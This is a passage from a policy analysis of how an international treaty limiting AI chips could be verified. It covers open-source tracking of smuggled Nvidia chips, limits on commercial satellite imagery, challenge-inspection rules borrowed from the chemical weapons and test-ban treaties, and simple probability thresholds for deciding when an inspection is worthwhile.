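C4ADS works from individual transactions. Besides the 56 chips in university contracts, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The contracts and shipments together are worth about $15 million, or 3 per cent of the value of what prosecutors say one company sent to China in about three weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Another open-source group, All Eyes on Wagner (2025), traced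 six shipments worth $642,060.

Tenders show what a buyer wanted, which may differ from what it obtained. The data company WireScreen went through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and mapped 374 companies, according to Costello (2026). Tom's Hardware reports about 500 instances of military units trying to get AI chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a tender, not yet awarded, in which a Shanghai university sought two Nvidia A800s and ten gaming cards. Chinese officials also remove the names of sensitive buyers from procurement data, according to The Wire China, so the records are least informative about the buyers that matter most.

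Small totals like these could still help to test a declaration. If a treaty covered every chip, however few a buyer had, inspectors could check whether the state had declared the 56 chips in the university contracts. If a state left out one chip in ten at random, the chance that all 56 would appear is only about 0.3 per cent. But universities bought chips in batches, so the 56 amount to fewer than 56 independent checks, and a government hiding a cluster would not choose at random which chips to omit. The test would catch a state that had never counted its smuggled chips much more easily than one concealing a particular site.

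Journalists can get smugglers to talk, which analysts of documents usually can't. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so sellers have less reason to hide from reporters. In mid-2024 The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million, according to congressional testimony by Allen. That December it reported that smugglers were copying the serial numbers of Super Micro servers onto other machines before inspections. Prosecutors alleged a very similar trick more than a year later.

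Prosecutors charged six men in three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to CyberScoop, though most of those charges are unproven. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier dismissed reports of diversion as "tall tales". Smugglers may exaggerate to attract customers, and a reporter who meets eight networks can't tell how many others there are.

### Whether they deserve more trust than governments

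On chips, outside analysts have the better record so far, though it is a short one. The Center for a New American Security was estimating 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone when two former Biden officials still put the total at about 25,000. The later official minimum of 115,000 was much closer to the think tank's central estimate, but that estimate's range was so wide that almost any plausible total would have fallen within it.

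The later official figure may not be independent either, because governments read these analysts too. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, for example, used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and warned that the Chinese part should be treated as a minimum. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, another outside estimate, expresses the hope that Washington secretly has a credible figure of its own. A verifying body that received an American estimate would have to ask whether the figure had originally come from Epoch AI.

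The most obvious reason to doubt these analysts is their funding. C4ADS reportedly gets most of its funding from the United States, and it recommends stronger enforcement of American export rules. That doesn't make its shipping records false, but it helps explain why the group looks for Nvidia chips in China and not for undeclared chips in Texas. Intelligence from a rival has the same selection problem. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* likewise uses Chinese military tenders to argue for tighter controls. Epoch AI publishes its methods, but in 2025 it admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark it had built.

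Agencies may also steer analysts without paying them. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the government, runs a public project called Tearline in which outside research groups publish analysis of such images. Open collaboration like this is fairly harmless. A quiet hint to look at a certain valley is more of a problem, because the analyst might honestly describe the result as a lucky find. The image would still be genuine, but the finding would no longer be a second, independent reason to suspect that valley. Natanz shows that outsiders may be unable to establish whether an agency prompted a finding, even after twenty years.

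Analysts also borrow from one another and from the press. In 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents to help *The New York Times* identify 12 state-linked buyers of restricted chips. The newspaper and C4ADS are therefore a single source for that finding.

Open-source analysts' mistakes are corrected mainly when other analysts expose them, as happened with the photograph of the door. This works well when the claim is dramatic and the evidence is public, but less well when the claim is a dull figure in a long report or the analyst holds the evidence privately. The footnotes to the C4ADS fact sheet describe its procurement records as "available upon request", which is better than keeping them secret but gives a Chinese critic little assurance. No rule requires a think tank to announce a correction, and the newspapers that repeated the original claim may never notice it.

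### Who can look at whom

Anyone in China who did this work on Chinese data centres would take a serious personal risk. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American corporate research firm, and detained five Chinese employees. A revised counter-espionage law took effect that July and widened the range of information the state protects. Analysts elsewhere can still use satellite images and whatever Chinese records remain online.

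Chinese analysts are freer to study the United States. The Chinese company MizarVision has published satellite images of American military activity in the war with Iran. In May 2026 Washington sanctioned it and two other Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). American data centres would give such analysts plenty of material. In Memphis the local utility published the position and capacity of substations at xAI's Colossus. Aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines on a site with permits for 15, the Federation of American Scientists report says, and xAI began removing the extra ones after complaints.

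Analysts using open sources would therefore check an American declaration more thoroughly than a Chinese one. Washington might resent that, and Beijing might still distrust the system because most experienced analysts live in countries allied with the United States. Groups in neutral states could help, since they can use European satellite images and most trade databases. They would need money and some years of practice, and few have started studying chips.

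### When satellite companies stop selling

Much of this work depends on a few companies that governments can influence. On 6 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf region by four days, and later by fourteen. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

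The company later restored about 250,000 images, taken since 9 March, of nearly 800 Iranian sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. On 3 July, LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting, said that limits remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. At the end of November companies were still withholding pictures of the war at Washington's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

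For Iran, the gap lasted almost four months. In that time, a cluster of 150,000 H100s could have carried out about 500 training runs of the size that the draft treaty would ban. The late release is still useful because the archive shows when a building went up and when its cooling fans started, but it comes too late for inspectors who want to arrive before the servers are moved.

American law has allowed the government to order such restrictions since the 1990s, under a licence condition called shutter control. The government has never formally used this power, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and has usually not needed it. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. Defence and intelligence customers now make up a fast-growing share of Planet Labs' business, so the company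 has good reason to agree to a government request.

Analysts found partial substitutes. The European company Airbus sells single images for a few hundred dollars, and the European Union's Copernicus satellites provide coarser ones for free. *The Washington Post* used pictures that Iran had released of damage to American bases. Its reporters compared them with older Planet Labs images and with Copernicus images, judged them genuine, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. A verifying body could check images from a government with a stake in the outcome the same way, as long as it had an independent archive to compare them with.

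The body should have contracts with suppliers in several countries, as the IAEA does, and keep its own archive of images of sites above a certain power level. The treaty could also forbid parties from restricting commercial images of data centres. Parties would probably break this rule in wartime, but the breach would be visible to everyone.

### How a verifying body could use them

Open-source analysts would be most reliable on large sites that a state has already declared. If China declared 30,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, the cooling equipment there would need an explanation. Finding undeclared sites is much harder. Suppose the 150,000 missing chips are in 15 buildings among 5,000 similar industrial ones, and that analysts recognise 90 per cent of the real sites and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the others. They would flag about 14 real sites and 100 other buildings, so about one flag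 in eight would be right. The body should treat such flags as leads and compare them with electricity data and manufacturers' records before contacting anyone.

A published finding can also corroborate a secret report without exposing its source. The body would first have to establish that the analyst found the site without help from the intelligence service that supplied the report. It could ask the analyst, in confidence, what first drew their attention to the site, and ask the service whether it had briefed any outsiders. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the body could still use the analyst's pictures, but it should not count the analyst's suspicion as a second report.

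A more ambitious idea is to accredit some groups as official challengers. A rough precedent is the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report that campaigners have produced since 1999 on how states comply with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It has no power over governments, but they use it. A chip treaty could go a little further and entitle accredited groups to a written answer from the body within, say, thirty days, with reasons if it rejects the claim. The body would still decide whether to approach the state, since otherwise a government could set up a friendly charity and use it to harass a rival.

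Accreditation should depend more on how a group works than on its nationality. The group would have to publish its evidence or deposit it with the body, name its funders, report any tips from governments and keep a public list of its corrections. It would also state how likely it thought each claim was, so that the body could track how often the group was right. Groups could take the same kind of blind test suggested earlier for intelligence analysts.

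Grants from the treaty's budget would make the groups less dependent on any one government, but the treaty body would be funding some of its critics and might be slow to renew grants to the harshest ones. A state could also promise not to prosecute accredited analysts on its territory. China would probably refuse to promise this, and the United States might refuse to accredit a Chinese company that had photographed American bases.

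## From an accusation to an inspection

Analysts and intelligence services can point to a building, but inspectors still have to get inside it. The IAEA can call for a special inspection when it judges that a state has given it too little information, but in North Korea this never led to a visit. Two other treaties let any member start the process. They differ in what evidence counts and how many governments it takes to stop a visit.

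### Chemical weapons: hard to block, never used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members the stronger right. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and must include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. Article IX does not restrict the kind of source, so a request could rest on a clerk's account or a photograph.

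The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 member states, a three-quarters majority, vote against it within 12 hours. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

Getting into the building takes longer. Under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. It may dispute the site's boundary for several days but must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of landing. According to the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the inspection ends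 at most 192 hours after landing, which leaves 84 hours inside if the inspectors enter at the 108-hour limit.

Once inspectors are there, the state can use "managed access" to protect its secrets. It can cover equipment, log off its computers or admit only some inspectors to a room. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspicion.

No member is publicly known to have ever requested a challenge inspection, and the wording of Article IX has not changed. The United States has accused other members of cheating, and Cuba has accused the United States over the American base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither requested an inspection. In October 2021, 45 members used a milder procedure in the same article to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The procedure obliges a state to answer questions within ten days. Russia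 replied with questions of its own, and the matter did not lead to an inspection.

Governments rarely explain why they don't request inspections, but some possible reasons follow from the rules. The accuser has to hand over information, which may expose a source. The accused may have five days between the notice and the visit, and finding an empty building would embarrass the accuser. The accused could also demand a visit to one of the accuser's military sites in return. Some officials and analysts have warned that the right to request inspections will stop deterring anyone if nobody uses it.

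### Nuclear tests: a vote before every visit

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, would ban all nuclear explosions. Any member could request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to vote for it within 96 hours (CTBTO, 2023), so 22 members could block it by abstaining. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection would go ahead as long as at least 11 members of its own council did not vote against it.

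This rule was a compromise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty, describes a long dispute between supporters of "red-light" approval, who wanted every inspection to go ahead unless the council voted against it, and supporters of "green-light" approval, who wanted the council to vote in favour first. Some green-light supporters wanted to require a two-thirds majority.

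Negotiators also disagreed about evidence. Some states wanted to exclude national technical means because the few countries with good satellites and sensors would use them selectively, but the United States insisted on including them. A request must therefore rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. If a chip treaty copied this rule, a satellite picture of the factory's new substation would probably count, but the freight clerk's report would not, even though sources like the clerk are the most likely to know what is inside.

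The accused state would receive the request within six hours and have 72 hours to explain itself. Inspectors would arrive within six days and could stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with the council's approval. Several days' notice does less harm here than with chips, because inspectors can drill for radioactive material underground. But some traces fade quickly, so the negotiators let the council consider the request while the accused state was preparing its answer.

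Nobody has used the clause, because the treaty has not entered into force. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Members can propose amendments to the clause only after the treaty enters into force. Neither treaty's voting rule has been used in a real case.

### What the AI proposals would do

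The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on its members' intelligence services to find hidden chips. Its technical body would have a division for receiving reports from these services, and members would promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum, and revealing a whistleblower's identity would violate the agreement.

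The draft would also require the body to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American report about a cluster in China would therefore go to Beijing. Even if the body removed the clerk's name, the date and address might identify him. The rule is meant to let each power check the other independently, but it would discourage both from sharing their best evidence.

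Any member could request a challenge inspection based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activity. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. Each state would receive at most 20 of these inspections a year.

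The weak point is how visits are approved. The draft requires consensus on an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues model the draft on the chemical weapons treaty but leave out its rule that the accused state cannot vote. They are probably right that neither power would join a body that could overrule it. Still, the veto would protect the two states most able to build a hidden cluster. It would matter less for a suspected site in a country such as Malaysia, which both powers might want to inspect. A possible compromise is to let a visit go ahead unless both powers object.

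The number 20 is also a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the American defence website War on the Rocks, that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which needed inspections most.

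Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A joint body would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. He thinks each step could make another harder. A state that fears spying limits access, which leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. He proposes "filterability", designing the checks to reveal whether a state complies and as little else as possible. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

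Daley's argument applies most strongly to declared data centres, where inspectors would check what working machines do. At a suspected site, they would mainly need to check whether thousands of AI chips are there, which they can do without learning much about anyone's work.

### When a visit is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of inspecting a state that turns out to be innocent, including the secrets it exposes and the goodwill it loses. Let L be the loss from leaving a real hidden stock alone. If p is the chance that the stock exists, inspecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and staying away has an expected loss of p × L. Inspecting is better when:

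p > C ÷ (C + L)

The threshold is 20 per cent if L is four times C, and 50 per cent if they are equal. The table applies the rule to the earlier estimates for a state that may be hiding 150,000 H100-equivalents.

| Evidence | Chance of a hidden stock | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% | A visit is worthwhile if L is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report from an unbiased service | 60% | Inspect | Inspect | two-thirds of C |
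| One accusation from a biased rival | 33% | Inspect | Do not inspect | twice C |
| No report from the unbiased service | 10% | Do not inspect | Do not inspect | nine times C |

Two governments that agree on the probability can therefore disagree about the visit. An ally of the accused will give more weight to the harm of intrusion, and a rival will give more to the harm of missing a cluster. Sixteen undeclared chips would justify much less intrusion than 150,000, so governments could settle the ratio of these weights for each size of stock when they negotiate the treaty, before anyone knows which state will be accused first.

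Scher and colleagues believe that a secret project could lead to human extinction, which would make L far more than nine times C. On that view, the body should inspect even where nobody has reported anything, and the limit on visits matters more than the threshold. The body would then send its inspectors to the sites where p × L is highest.

The simple rule assumes that inspectors find any stock that is there. If they would find it only half the time, the benefit of a visit halves and, with L at four times C, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The rival's accusation only just reaches that threshold. A guilty state that delays a visit makes it look less worthwhile, which is another reason to penalise delay.

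A visit may also expose the source, even if the accusation is true. Suppose that a visit is certain to expose the clerk, and that the loss of this source is as large as C. If L is four times C, the threshold becomes 40 per cent. The unbiased report still justifies a visit, but the rival's accusation does not. Hiding the visit to the suspected factory among several routine ones would lower the threshold again.

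### After the servers have gone

The chemical weapons timetable would give a state plenty of time to empty a data hall, because at least 24 hours would pass between hearing the location and having to record departing vehicles. The 18,750 servers in the earlier example would fill about 120 lorries. A large crew loading one lorry an hour could remove a fifth of the servers, with 30,000 chips, in that time. If the state instead left the cluster running for the five days before inspectors got in, it could complete more than sixty training runs of the size that the draft would ban. That figure uses the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume. At the slower speed assumed earlier, it would be about twenty.

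The exit rules also suit chemicals better than computers. Inspectors may check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. A car could carry dozens of chips removed from servers, and a technician could pocket a storage drive holding a trained model. The draft's right to search everyone leaving is therefore more useful, although someone could also send a model out over a network cable.

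An empty hall is weaker evidence that there is no hidden cluster if the inspection was delayed, as in the earlier example of the rival's accusation. With that example's odds of finding the servers, an empty hall would lower a 60 per cent chance of a hidden cluster to 13 per cent after a prompt visit but only to 43 per cent after a delayed one. Governments should agree in advance how long a delay makes an empty hall inconclusive, because the accused will otherwise present any empty hall as proof of innocence.

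Some evidence is harder to remove than the servers. A hall wired for the cluster's 200 megawatts has transformers, thick cables and cooling pipes to match. Electricity meters and the grid operator's logs would show whether that capacity was in use. Archived satellite images could show cooling fans turning the week before. Inspectors could look for rack marks on the floor and for spare parts and packaging with serial numbers. They could also interview the people who maintained the cooling. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation in some buildings. Aluminium smelters also need a great deal of power, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all of them to make sure that none conceals a data centre.

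Moving the chips would not solve the state's problem either. They would need just as much power to run elsewhere, so the body could watch for a new load. Storing them in a warehouse would avoid this, but they could not train anything there. The draft would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval for every transfer of AI chips, so fresh signs of an unannounced move would themselves be evidence of a violation. Without such a rule, the owner could say that it had sold its servers.

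Whoever keeps electricity records can falsify them, and a government can order a state-owned utility to do so. The records would be much harder to alter convincingly if the body received copies every month, before any accusation.

### How an innocent state could clear itself

Data centres hold secrets unrelated to a treaty. According to Daley, a monitor could learn which sites support national-security work, where a country's computing bottlenecks are, and how a company organises its most valuable process. Managed access as practised for chemical weapons is a poor remedy because it lets a state cover its computers and log them off. Computers are incidental at a chemical plant, but inspectors go to a suspected data centre to see them.

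Inspectors could often answer the main question without entering the building. Five megawatts is enough to run fewer than 4,000 H100s, so an accused building that has never drawn more than that can't have been running 150,000. A meter at the substation and a check for generators on the site would establish how much power the building has drawn, even if its contents are secret. The meter could not rule out chips in storage.

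If the building really is a large data centre, the state could let inspectors choose racks at random, as the chemical weapons treaty already permits for buildings and their contents. If one rack in ten held undeclared AI chips, a random sample of thirty racks would miss all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. Inspectors could compare the chips' electronic identities with the declaration without seeing any data. A government hiding fewer racks could still escape detection, so the sample would have to grow with the power the building uses.

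A state could also invite inspectors at once instead of waiting for a vote. A guilty state would have more to lose from this than an innocent one, so a prompt invitation would be evidence of innocence. An invitation would work only if the accusation names a place. If the accusation is that 150,000 chips are missing somewhere, inspecting one factory can't settle it, and the state has to produce its purchase and scrapping records instead. Either way, the body should publish a clear result instead of quietly dropping the case, since a state that has cooperated deserves a public answer.

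### What follows a refusal

Suppose that 80 per cent of guilty states would refuse a visit, and that 20 per cent of innocent states would do so to protect military secrets. A refusal would then raise the chance of a hidden stock from 33 to 67 per cent. If half of the innocent states would refuse, a refusal would raise the chance only to 44 per cent. Good managed access makes refusals rarer and more informative, because it leaves innocent states with fewer reasons to keep inspectors out.

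A treaty need not wait for that calculation. It can treat the refusal itself as the violation, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea, so nobody has to prove what is in the building. The chemical weapons treaty and the test ban also oblige a state to admit inspectors, and the chemical weapons treaty requires inspectors to report how much access they got. Under the test ban, members could suspend an offender's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations.

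The draft has no special penalty for refusing a challenge inspection. If its council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. But those decisions also need consensus, so the United States and China could each block action against itself.

A member with credible evidence could still take Protective Actions on its own. Outside emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both powers have a veto. The council would review the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and limits misuse. But such action could also turn a dispute over one building into a war between nuclear powers, and the bombing of Iran shows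 that strikes can end the access inspectors already have.

Daley proposes agreeing on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections and the suspension of market access, before any dispute. For chips, the first step could be a halt to new imports and to approvals of large training runs if the accused state misses the deadline for giving inspectors access. The halt should start automatically, because the state's allies could use a vote to delay it. Automatic penalties would also make a false accusation more damaging, so a quick review should reject frivolous inspection requests before any penalty can apply.

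### How false alarms wear out the right

Both existing treaties let members penalise frivolous or abusive inspection requests. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the accuser may have to pay some of the cost of the inspection. The test ban treaty would go further and allow the council to suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. An honest mistake should not count as frivolous or abusive.

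A few false reports are weak evidence about an accuser's reliability. If 60 per cent of a service's reports are true, three in a row will all be false about 6 per cent of the time. For the biased rival, whose accusations are true a third of the time, the figure is 30 per cent. A treaty that suspended an accuser after three false reports in a row would often suspend one whose reports were useful.

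A longer run of false alarms does weaken the right, in two ways. First, analysts have to raise their estimate of the accuser's false alarm rate. If the rival's rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent, its next accusation lifts the chance of a hidden stock from 20 to only 25 per cent. Second, other governments become less willing to support visits and more worried about spying, which raises C. If C doubles, so that L is only twice C, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent. An accusation that would once have justified a visit no longer does, even if this time the servers are there.

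Routine visits would reduce the damage. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. When visits are that common, a visit doesn't imply an accusation. If each party to a chip treaty had to use part of its inspection quota every year, finding an ordinary warehouse would be a normal result.
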